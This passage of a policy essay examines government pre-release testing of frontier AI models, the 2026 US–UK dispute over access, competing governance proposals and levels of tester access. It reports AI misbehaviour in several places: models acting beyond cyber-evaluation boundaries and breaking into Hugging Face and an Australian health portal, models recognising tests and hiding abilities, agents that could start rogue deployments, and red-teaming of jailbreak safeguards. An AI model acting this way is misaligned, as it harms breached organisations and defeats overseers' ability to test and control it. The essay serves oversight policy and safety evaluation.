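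The institute called its results "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models had done original security research of a kind it had not seen before. That is a reasonable inference about the models' ability, but the results are harder to apply to a real company. The simulated network had no human defenders, and a security team that noticed the intrusion early might have stopped it. The test shows that a model can find its way through a well-built network that nobody is monitoring, which roughly describes many real networks.

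OpenAI said that the institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and that customers got the model with stricter safeguards and extra vetting for wider access. The model had been on sale for about two weeks when the institute published its findings. The government learned of them somewhat earlier than the public, as the prime minister, Andy Burnham, received them before he spoke on 30 November about keeping AI under human control.

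Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, used the findings to advise businesses. It warned that some British business networks might now be at risk and that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. It also recommended that organisations disconnect any system that doesn't need the internet. As this example shows, access lets a government learn what a new model can do and tell people to prepare, which is more useful the sooner it happens.

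### Washington tightens control over the summer

The September 2026 request came after the US had restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models in June. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department issued an export control directive that barred non-US nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. It lifted the ban on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The government acted after discovering a jailbreak, and the ban covered even foreign staff at American AI companies, according to a Financial Times story relayed in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. Anthropic withdrew its most advanced models from the world market for several weeks. The European Commission responded that security was a shared concern and that such measures should not discriminate against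 partners.

Washington said it was worried that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models, as iTnews reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. Anthropic was already on poor terms with the administration, which had put it on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

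The same month, two White House offices, including the Office of the National Cyber Director, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). In July CNBC reported that the companies' lists of early partners would need government approval from then on. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* covered both that report and the denial from a White House official, who said that the government did not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies took part voluntarily.

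In August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks to Britain of losing access to the newest models.

### The request to test first, and its reversal

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and gave it only to vetted American organisations. The institute was not among them, and ITPro reported that this was the first Anthropic model the institute had not tested before release. Some Whitehall officials suspected that the US administration had asked for this, but had no confirmation at that point. De Zoete played the matter down in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. He wrote that nobody outside the United States had the model and that the institute was in daily conversation with Anthropic.

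On 24 September Politico reported a likely explanation. The Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American agencies had tested them. A senior US official said the reason was that the companies were American, and that this had been the policy with "every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

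Anthropic appears to have complied, though this is unproven. The company declined to comment on Politico's story. When it launched Mythos 5.1, it said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. That wording suggests Anthropic was not free to choose its own partners. But it may have held back without a specific request about this model. The government had forced its products off the world market three months earlier, so it had good reason to be cautious about giving foreigners access.

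OpenAI's conduct is harder to reconcile with the official's account. The British institute tested Astra before its release in September, although the policy supposedly applied to "every new frontier model". This may not have been an exception, because OpenAI had also submitted Astra to the American government. If the American review came first, OpenAI did what Washington wanted and still let the British test the model. The published accounts don't establish which test came first.

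Washington soon reversed its position. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give the institute early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied for the change and announced it in a speech in London the next day. He credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. When a Bloomberg reporter asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He added that he was very confident the institute would be able to test the latest generation of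 models.

Neither government is known to have published the terms, so it is unclear whether American agencies still get access first, with the British following before release, or whether a developer may now give a model to both at once. It is also unclear whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's statement about GPT-6.2 Astra is the best evidence that the reversal had practical effect, since that model came out in November and the institute had an early version. There is no comparable public evidence for Anthropic.

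### Access that depends on a foreign government's consent

Washington had a serious argument. If a new model can find weaknesses in software that runs power stations and banks, whoever has the model first can repair them, while everyone else is exposed until they catch up. According to Politico, the White House wanted time to secure American systems before the companies shared their models with partners. Security researchers follow a similar rule when they report a flaw privately to the software's maker and wait for a repair before telling anyone else. Each additional recipient is also another place from which a model or its results could leak, and testers often receive the version with its safeguards off. After the summer's break-ins, this concern was no longer just theoretical. The day before Politico's story, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government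 health data portal in June, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*.

The argument supports a short delay much better than leaving the British out. Britain is among America's closest intelligence partners, so there is little reason to fear diversion to a hostile military. British testers also help American security by reporting faults to American companies. The American testing center has a small budget and an acting director, and would benefit from the help.

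How much Britain loses under a US-first rule depends on timing. If American agencies finish in a week and the company then holds its launch for the British, the institute loses very little. But the June executive order allows the American government up to 30 days with a model, ending when the company releases it to trusted partners. If officials use the whole period, the institute gets the model no earlier than those partners do, unless the company delays its launch. A developer competing to release first will be reluctant to delay for a foreign agency with no power over it. If it doesn't delay, the US-first rule would in practice end British pre-release testing.

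The White House achieved all this with a request. Politico described the companies as having to choose between disappointing the British institute and angering the Trump administration, and they had seen in June what an angry administration could do. Britain had no comparable leverage. Its memoranda are not binding, and none covers what happens if another government objects. Even a British law compelling access would only have left the companies facing conflicting demands from two governments, and their staff, chips and headquarters are mostly in the United States.

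Google DeepMind is based in London and has given the institute the clearest written promise, but the party to the British memorandum is Google LLC, of Mountain View, California. Although reports of the September request named only OpenAI and Anthropic, Washington could make the same request of Google, which has at least as much business with the American government as its rivals do.

Other countries have less to bargain with than Britain, and a smaller institute that lost its access might not get it back. Britain recovered its access within weeks because it had a well-funded institute that the companies found useful, a minister who lobbied and a king who could bring people together. A South Korean official told MLex that American influence over the release of models such as Mythos had caused unease among the leading national AI safety institutes.

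Narayan has concluded that Britain needs to develop more technology of its own if it wants a say in how AI develops, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. That would take many years and a great deal of money. A cheaper and quicker step would be a written understanding with Washington stating how long American agencies may keep a model before the British see it. It would probably be no more enforceable than the memoranda with the companies, but the promise would at least come from the government that was able to stop the tests.

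## Four views of what these agreements should be

Washington's September request interrupted British testing without anyone breaking an agreement. This might show that access needs the force of law, or that the White House already has too much informal power over developers, and both readings have supporters. The wider debate has four main positions, though few people fit neatly into one. OpenAI, for example, has signed voluntary agreements but also asks Congress for compulsory testing and wants certified outside assessors.

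### Voluntary partnership

JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports that when Trump signed the June order, the White House contrasted his habit of working "hand-in-hand with American industry" with what it called Biden's top-down approach. The best argument for voluntary agreements is that engineers can share alarming findings with the government without waiting for lawyers. Suppose an engineer finds that a new model did something alarming in a test. Under a voluntary agreement, she can call the government testers that day and look at it with them. If the government could punish her company for what she found, the company's lawyers would want to review the finding first as potential evidence, and they might advise her to write less down next time.

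The officials and executives quoted when the agreements were announced spoke of early access and joint research and did not put the argument this way, but the record fits it fairly well. Developers often supply models with safeguards turned off, though no known law requires it. Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026) records a British minister telling the House of Lords in January that the institute had tested more than 30 frontier models and that its findings were helping to strengthen safeguards, including those against hacking. Even Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who wants sharing to be compulsory, conceded in *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) that "good actors" worked with the government quickly and without prompting after Anthropic announced Mythos.

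He added that "there are bad actors out there". This is a problem for a voluntary approach, because the good behaviour of volunteers is poor evidence of how others will behave. Supporters of the order worry about this too. In *Beware of Today’s Executive Order on AI Vanishing Without Legislation*, Steidler expected the voluntary framework to do good, but warned that other developers would eventually skirt it and that later executive orders would revoke it.

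Defenders of voluntary access can reply that only a handful of companies train such models, that nearly all the American ones already cooperate, and that Congress can still act if one refuses. This is a fair answer if a company refuses outright, but it is much less reassuring if a company generally cooperates but keeps quiet about one model, because outsiders would probably never find out.

A British minister defended the government's mix of binding rules on how people use AI, voluntary requirements and the institute's expertise. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, objected that the institute's pre-release analysis had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief. A compulsory test might have missed the images too, if the testers were only testing for weapons and hacking risks. But the institute cannot make a company fix the problems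 testers find, even if the company willingly hands over its model.

### A legal duty under published rules

Critics of the American scheme make two separate demands, that the government publish its rules and that the law compel companies to take part.

The demand for publication grew in August, after the White House declared the framework complete without describing it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on August 3 that officials would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Three sources told Axios the next day that only participating companies would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Several technology companies went to Washington that same day to review what Forlini (2026), writing in Fortune, called the current draft. That description seems inconsistent with the White House's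 claim that the framework was complete. If officials were still taking comments, the companies under review helped shape rules that nobody else could read.

On 9 September, 28 groups wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Semafor first reported the letter (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort, which brought together groups that seldom agree on regulation, from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the consumer advocates of Public Citizen. The signatories accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions for security or confidentiality, but they wanted to see the standards, the requirements and how the process operates.

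The groups gave several reasons. The government would get priority access to a very powerful technology and the power to restrict the public's access to it, and voters could not judge how it used either. Members of Congress were trying to write frontier AI legislation without having seen the administration's scheme. A framework known only to the largest companies would put small and open-source developers at a disadvantage. This last reason seems the most concrete, because a small developer cannot prepare for a review whose procedure it has never seen.

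Nowhere in the letter do the groups ask for compulsory access. A voluntary scheme with published rules would satisfy them.

Some legislators want more than voluntary agreements. Representative Beyer, in *AI Caucus Co-Chair Beyer Response to Trump’s Latest AI Executive Order*, called the "largely voluntary and classified approach" insufficient because companies could still release powerful models without meaningful evaluation. He also criticized the order for having no procedure for responding to identified threats, but did not propose an alternative law in that statement. Gottheimer was more specific, saying that developers must share dangerous models with the government before release, in a process that "can't be bureaucratic" but "shouldn't be optional".

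In Britain two parliamentary committees have reached similar conclusions. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* points out that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or stop a release. The committee wants an independent oversight body that can impose sanctions, and prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the Commons committee that covers business and science listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten critical weaknesses. That committee wants a regulator that could pause high-risk training and delay or prohibit a release.

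The Commons committee would keep this regulator separate from the institute. This partly answers the worry about lawyers, because a company might still speak freely to testers who cannot punish it. How much it helps depends on what the testers must pass on to the regulator. If every finding goes straight there, the lawyers will still read the findings first.

Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, raise practical objections to the human rights committee's plan. An act would take time to draft, developers keep updating their models after release, and a single body covering every sector might not understand any sector well enough. These objections apply mostly to a general AI regulator. Requiring a few companies to show their models to an institute that already tests them would be a much smaller undertaking. The government's reply to the committee was due by 14 November,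 and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without commitments.

In Washington the main complaint is about motives. Critics close to the White House say the big AI companies want rules that would protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller rivals, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. OpenAI answers that the rules should cover only the few laboratories building the most capable systems. That would spare small developers as long as Congress keeps the threshold high. Oddly, the two camps accuse each other of the same thing, since the 28 groups also think the present secrecy favours the largest companies.

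### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules

On the day of the coalition letter, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked Congress for binding safety rules, a reversal for a company that had resisted regulation. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, listed testing, independent assessment, security and incident reporting, but did not spell out any right of government access. He referred readers to a blueprint for the details, which OpenAI had published on 2 June, the day Trump signed his order.

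The blueprint, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), includes access, at least by implication. OpenAI proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before public release, which CAISI could hardly do without access to them. The developer would then publish the findings and explain how it had responded, which would be a big change from the secrecy of the August framework.

The proposed requirement would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. On CAISI's present budget, the requirement might never take effect, or the center might miss most of its deadlines. OpenAI asks Congress to fund the center properly, make it permanent and give it access to classified computers, and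 the rest of the plan depends on Congress agreeing.

For models that stay inside a company, OpenAI would rely on periodic assessments by organisations certified by CAISI. These assessors would examine highly capable internal deployments, security, monitoring, and progress towards AI systems that improve their own successors, and CAISI would receive their findings. The blueprint does not settle whether officials or assessors may see weights, models with safeguards turned off, or compute logs, and it would give officials no right to enter in an emergency.

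OpenAI's position on incident reporting changed over the summer. In June it proposed compulsory reports of serious incidents involving *deployed* models. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, an incident the proposed rule would arguably not have covered. By September Lehane wanted developers to notify the victims when a model broke through another organisation's security "during development or evaluation". He also supported federal reporting of other serious incidents, but OpenAI had not yet worked out which ones.

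### Outside evaluators

The third position is that independent specialists should do most of the examining, and the government should receive their findings or make the final decision. Its most prominent supporter is Anthropic's Dario Amodei. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out a three-part plan for developing AI at a "balanced rate", according to LBC's *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI, committee warns*. One part was to place outside evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) reported.

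There is a good case for using outside testers, because they can concentrate on one company for weeks without waiting for Congress to fund a bigger testing center. METR's three-week attack on Anthropic's internal defences showed how much testers can find when they focus this way.

The problem is that developers can limit what evaluators see or dispense with them altogether, as the Associated Press noted. The Commons committee also heard that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access. Evaluators who hope to be invited back therefore have a reason to be tactful. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, wondered what role government testers would have left if companies set up their own evaluation systems and hired outside firms as well.

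In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, published Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, a plan under which developers would no longer choose or pay their evaluators. Liu starts from the fact that, as she reads the June order, the NSA director both sets the threshold and applies it. She argues that nobody with the relevant expertise outside the agency could therefore catch a mistake.

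Her remedy is to bring in federally funded research and development centres. These are organisations such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and parts of MITRE, which do long-term technical work for the government under contract. The plan would work roughly like this:

1. The Defense Department designates qualified centres as assessors.
2. A centre assesses the developer's model against the government's standards, inside its own secure facilities.
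3. Officials with security clearances receive the assessment and make the final decision.

Liu compares the arrangement with FedRAMP, the programme through which outside assessors check cloud services before federal agencies authorise them. The centres' agreements with their government sponsors restrict outside work, so the centres do not depend on developers' money and have no stake in the result. Liu admits that adding an assessor takes time and resources, but she thinks this is manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, technical staff and secure sites.

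The plan makes the assessors independent of the developers but not of the government. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would choose the centres and already pays them. Liu counts the centres' working relationships with the agencies as an advantage. These relationships do help with speed, but a centre may hesitate to tell a major customer that its threshold is badly set. An earlier proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, would put a research centre of the same type under the Commerce Department, with model evaluation among its tasks. A civilian sponsor would make the assessor more independent of the NSA.

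Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for "trusted partners". The order contains none, so nobody can check whether a chosen company deserved to be selected. But her plan keeps participation voluntary, so a developer could avoid the research centres as easily as it can avoid the NSA.

### Narrow access

People who want government access kept narrow usually worry about delay. They often cite David Sacks, though his objections are less well documented than his influence. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, reports only that he "raised concerns" about the earlier draft of the June order. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* attributes the postponement of the May signing to discussions inside the administration about balancing oversight with innovation. Trump stated the argument most clearly when he said, according to CBS News, that he did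 not want the federal government to slow innovation.

The draft that Trump rejected in May still allowed up to 90 days of government access, BGR reports, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. A month can matter a great deal at the current pace. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about ten weeks apart, so a full 30-day review would take up roughly two-fifths of that interval if all other work stopped. But much of the work would continue, because officials can test a model while the company finishes its own checks. OpenAI submitted Astra for review and still released it.

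Industry also fears that a voluntary review might become mandatory. Sean Cooksey, BGR's managing director and a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought the signed order was substantially the same as the draft apart from the shorter review, so Sacks had won on timing but lost the larger dispute. The "same general fears" about a mandatory system therefore remained, he wrote.

Others worry less about delay than about how a president might use the power. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was framing model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy and executive discretion. He thinks this framing overshadows AI's risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights, and that officials should explain their decisions in public. Toh did not ask for narrower access, and he also objected to letting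 the companies police themselves.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* sets out the fear of abuse most fully. Adam Conner of the center, a liberal think tank, argues that the scheme is voluntary "in name only". He sees the June export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. When OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 two weeks later, Altman said publicly that the government had requested this, and the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. The White House denies approving releases, but a company that had seen what happened to Anthropic would have had reason to fear launching without the government's agreement.

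Conner describes some hypothetical abuses. An administration could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. A president could hold back one company's model while letting through one from a competitor in which his family had invested. Conner has no evidence that either has happened, but argues that under secret rules nobody outside would know if it had.

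Any plan to narrow what the government can see has to account for the break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. An unreleased model helped to carry it out, and a short look at products just before launch would not have covered that model. Officials who know less can also give fewer warnings like the one British businesses received in December.

People who fear abuse can answer this better than people who fear delay, because they can limit what officials do with their access without limiting the access. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to make the power temporary and subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* quotes Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, on a simpler safeguard.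 Ball thought OpenAI's proposed compulsory testing was "reasonable" because a civilian agency would do it in mostly unclassified ways, whereas the order's classified process might turn into a licensing system.

Favouritism and delay therefore need different remedies. Publishing the criteria for trusted partners would make favouritism harder without lengthening reviews. Cutting the review to 14 days would reduce delay but would not make secret favours any harder.

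### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about how far to trust companies or presidents, and evidence may not change many minds. But a good deal of it turns on questions of fact:

- **Do companies tell officials less when the law makes them tell something?** The case for voluntary partnership depends heavily on this. American and British testers have worked almost entirely with volunteers, so their own record cannot answer it.
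- **Does a cooperative company stay cooperative when a finding could cost it a launch?** If so, a legal duty would add little except against developers that refuse from the start. If not, voluntary access would fail when officials most need it.
- **How long does a useful review take, and how much of that time delays a release?** Industry officials wanted 14 days, the May draft had 90, and neither figure came with a public account of what testers could do in the time.
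- **Can outside evaluators see enough without official backing?** Amodei's plan assumes that companies will let them. The Federation of American Scientists would use centres with secure sites and government contracts, but a developer would still have to agree to take part.
- **Has the American government used its early access to favour or punish anyone?** Outsiders can't tell while the framework and its reviews are secret. Publishing the rules would not prove that officials had behaved well, but it would give Congress and the courts something to compare their conduct with.

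## How deep access goes and how deep it needs to go

A developer can truthfully announce that a government tested its model whether officials had a chat window for four days or access to the model's inner workings for two months. The American agreements are unpublished, and the one British memorandum that promises access to models doesn't define "access". Most of what outsiders know about how deep the access goes comes from companies, testers and journalists.

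*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful way to sort these descriptions, by how much of the model testers can access, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. With black-box access, testers can only send queries and read the responses. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals and some ability to retrain it, and white-box access removes most of the limits. The paper suggests that black-box access may be enough for a minor update, grey-box for a significant jump in capability, and white-box for a step change or when the release decision depends on the result.

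Time limits what testers can do, whatever their depth of access. With three weeks or less, they usually cannot design new tests or repeat the ones that failed. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Trump's June order sets a maximum of 30 calendar days, which contain 20 to 22 working days, roughly the European minimum. In 2025 UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

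The levels in this table start with the model and end with the company that runs it. A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps secret.

| Level | Is a government publicly known to have had it? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Yes, the US and UK, before and after release |
| Safeguards-off model | Yes, the US and UK |
| Written reasoning | In part: UK AISI has read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models |
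| Fine-tuning | Not on a closed frontier model |
| Activations and weights | Not on a closed frontier model |
| Records of internal deployment | Only summaries, such as those California requires |
| Compute logs | No |
| Evaluators inside the company | No, only private organisations |

### Ordinary queries

At this level, testers type prompts and read answers much as a customer would, but they get access earlier and often without a customer's usage limits. They can find out how the product behaves, whether known jailbreaks work, and roughly what it can do when it cooperates. The developer has to do little more than provide some staff time and accept the risk that someone talks about the model before launch.

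One limit is that sampling can miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 10% chance of seeing that answer (1 − 0.9999^1000) and would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance. If customers asked the question a million times a day, they would get about a hundred dangerous answers. This example also assumes that the tester already knows which question to ask. Charnock and colleagues point out that sampling cannot efficiently cover everything a user might type, and that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

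A fairly small but useful addition to testers' access is the probability that a language model assigns to every possible next word or piece of a word. With these probabilities, testers can calculate how likely a particular answer is without waiting for it to turn up, provided they can write the answer down beforehand. The risk for the developer is that someone can also use the probabilities to work out the model's size and parts of its design.

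### A safeguards-off model

Testers can use a model without safeguards to learn roughly what a criminal could get from it after a successful jailbreak. They still need the ordinary version to find out how hard that jailbreak would be. They learn the most when they can switch safeguards off one at a time, because they can then see which ones are effective.

A low score remains ambiguous even here. The model may lack the skill, may have detected the test and performed below its ability, or may need a little extra training to show the skill.

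To provide a model with its safeguards off, the developer has to let outsiders use a version it would never sell, and its engineers have to build and support that version. Testers also have to contain the model. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which models acted beyond the intended boundaries of a cyber evaluation. It attributed the incidents to the test configurations and controls, combined with the models' growing abilities. A government that asks for models with their safeguards off therefore needs secure places to run them.

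NIST has said developers often supply such models to CAISI, but the tests the companies described in 2025 give a much better idea of what governments receive with them.

### The safeguard tests of 2025

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both published on 12 September, describe each company's work with the American and British testers.

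OpenAI's work with the British institute concerned biological misuse. It gave the testers:

- unreleased prototypes of its safeguards
- helpful-only models
- its internal policy guidance on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor for such misuse.

OpenAI also disabled some protections and the system that bans suspicious accounts during the tests, so the testers could keep going where an ordinary attacker would have lost access. From May until the release of GPT-5 in August, the two teams met about once a week. OpenAI would strengthen a safeguard, and the institute would attack it again. The institute filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI does not say how many of the vulnerabilities it fixed, but some reports led it to change the product, others to change how it enforced its policies, and others to retrain its filters.

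CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and later attacked the released version. It found two new vulnerabilities that could, in certain circumstances, have let a skilled attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's attack succeeded about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker and changed its mind only after further analysis, which a team with three days might not have done.

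Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the system it uses to spot and prevent jailbreaks. It supplied models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, along with design details, known vulnerabilities and its detailed content rules. The testers could also see the scores the classifiers gave each attempt. Anthropic describes five of the weaknesses found, from before and after release, but gives no total. It patched some of them. It restructured its safeguards in response to another, because a patch would have left similar attacks open. When it published the post, it was still using the results of a recent one to make improvements.

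All the figures come from the companies. UK AISI welcomed the two posts and NIST (2025) confirmed that CAISI's work had led to security improvements, but both referred readers to the companies for the details. OpenAI also notes that some of the "more than a dozen" failures would have been much harder to find without the institute's tools and information, which real attackers would not have had.

The access was deep in one area, the companies' filters. Charnock and colleagues class seeing the filters' responses as grey-box access and count the filters' design as a substantial disclosure. But neither company mentions letting the governments retrain a model, look at its activations or study how staff used it internally. A company gains directly from help with its filters but much less from showing officials how it does its research, so voluntary access probably goes deepest where the developer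 would have wanted help anyway.

### The model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers often show customers only a summary, partly because a rival could train its own model on the full text.

With the full text of a model's reasoning, a tester can often tell whether the model failed a task because it was unable to do it or chose not to, and can also find dangerous planning behind an answer that looks harmless. Reading the reasoning takes little effort compared with everything further down the table, and it needs no access to the weights.

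A model's written reasoning can leave things out and may not match the computation that produced the answer, so a transcript that shows no problem is weaker evidence than one that does. Charnock and colleagues list developers' techniques for keeping the reasoning faithful among the information that could be useful to evaluators.

OpenAI showed the British institute the reasoning of its safety monitors, which helped the testers understand why a monitor had missed something. Reading the reasoning of the model under test is a different kind of access. Neither company's 2025 post mentions it, although private evaluators have had it.

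### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on chosen examples. Safety training often suppresses an ability without removing it, and a little fine-tuning may bring it back. Testers who can fine-tune a model can more reliably estimate the most it could do if misused. This access matters most if customers will be able to fine-tune the model or if someone might steal it.

If testers train a model on chemistry and it then does well at chemistry, some of the skill may have come from their examples, so they have to compare it with an older or weaker model that received the same training.

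When testers deliberately fine-tune a model to be more dangerous, the developer has to provide chips and engineers. The resulting model and the training examples, which show how to make it more dangerous, both need protection. But the weights can stay on the company's servers throughout, because testers can send in the examples and query the model remotely.

### Activations and weights

Activations are the numbers a model computes while it works on a prompt. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed between rounds of training, activations change with every word. A tester who can read them can train a small detector, called a probe, on cases where she knows the model is lying, then try it on cases where she doesn't know whether it is. She can also change the activations and see how the model's behaviour changes.

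The main reason for wanting deeper access is that models have become better at recognising tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that this increasingly affects tests for deception and other behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. If a model behaves honestly because it has recognised a test, its honesty is poor evidence of how it will behave in real use. Apollo raised this problem in 2025 about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed low rates of deception in Apollo's tests. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from deeper access, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting Apollo, since anyone who relies on a model's outward behaviour has the same problem.

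A probe that detects lies testers have staged may miss other kinds, and a negative result would not prove that a model is safe. Testers also cannot learn from activations what the company has been using the model for.

White-box access also carries the most risk for the developer. Charnock and colleagues report that someone with enough access to activations and related signals might reconstruct parts of a model, perhaps even the weights. A rival or foreign state that stole the weights would have the whole product. Developers can provide white-box access without handing over a copy of the model by having testers work at the company's offices, or through an interface that runs their analyses on the company's machines and returns the results.

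For now, officials can examine some Chinese models more deeply than most American ones. CAISI can download GLM-5.2, retrain it and read every activation because Z.ai published the weights. CAISI needs the company's permission to do the same with an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and no government has publicly said it got that permission.

### Records of internal deployment

Every level of access described so far concerns the model. A tester with all of them could still know very little about AI-accelerated research, in which a company uses its models to develop better ones.

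Suppose a company finishes training a model in January and releases it in July. From January, its staff use thousands of copies of the model to write code, run experiments and produce training data for its successor. In June, government testers correctly find that the model can do research tasks that would take a person a day. But by then the successor may be half trained, partly through that model's work, and the testers don't know it exists.

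Testing in January instead would help only a little. How much a model speeds up research depends on how many copies the company runs, which tasks it gives them, how often a person checks their work, and whether the company has enough chips for the experiments they propose. Two companies with the same model could get very different results, so no test of the model alone can measure the speedup.

Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of release because what a company does with its internal models today helps determine which products exist later, and when. They add that even rules on deployment can miss internal models, since a company may label a system as research while its staff depend on it every day.

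Internal versions may also be less restricted than the ones customers get. *AI Behind Closed Doors* suggested this in 2025 but called it speculative, because outsiders had little information. The Hugging Face break-in of 2026 involved models running without guardrails in a test, which is consistent with that suggestion.

Regular records of internal use would fill much of this gap, because officials could ask about a system before anyone planned to release it. The developer would have to keep collecting this information, and the records would reveal a good deal about its research plans.

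METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the deepest published work of this kind. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information than evaluators had received before. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments (agents running without the company's authority), but could not have made them very robust. It expected their robustness to increase substantially within months. A government that only tested products before release would have had no comparable estimate.

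Companies' own evidence on accelerated research has been weak. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic assessed the risk from automated research, relying partly on a survey about use of its models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Its objections to the survey included the sample size, the wording and coarseness of the questions, and the difficulty people have in answering such questions accurately, which earlier METR research had shown. Anthropic had therefore not shown how high the risk was, though these objections don't imply that it was high.

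Better measurement is possible in principle. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes a way to work out how much AI automation is speeding up capability growth inside a company, and OpenAI has asked governments to develop common ways to measure such progress. But until there is an agreed measure, officials could receive thousands of pages of records and still disagree about how fast a company was progressing.

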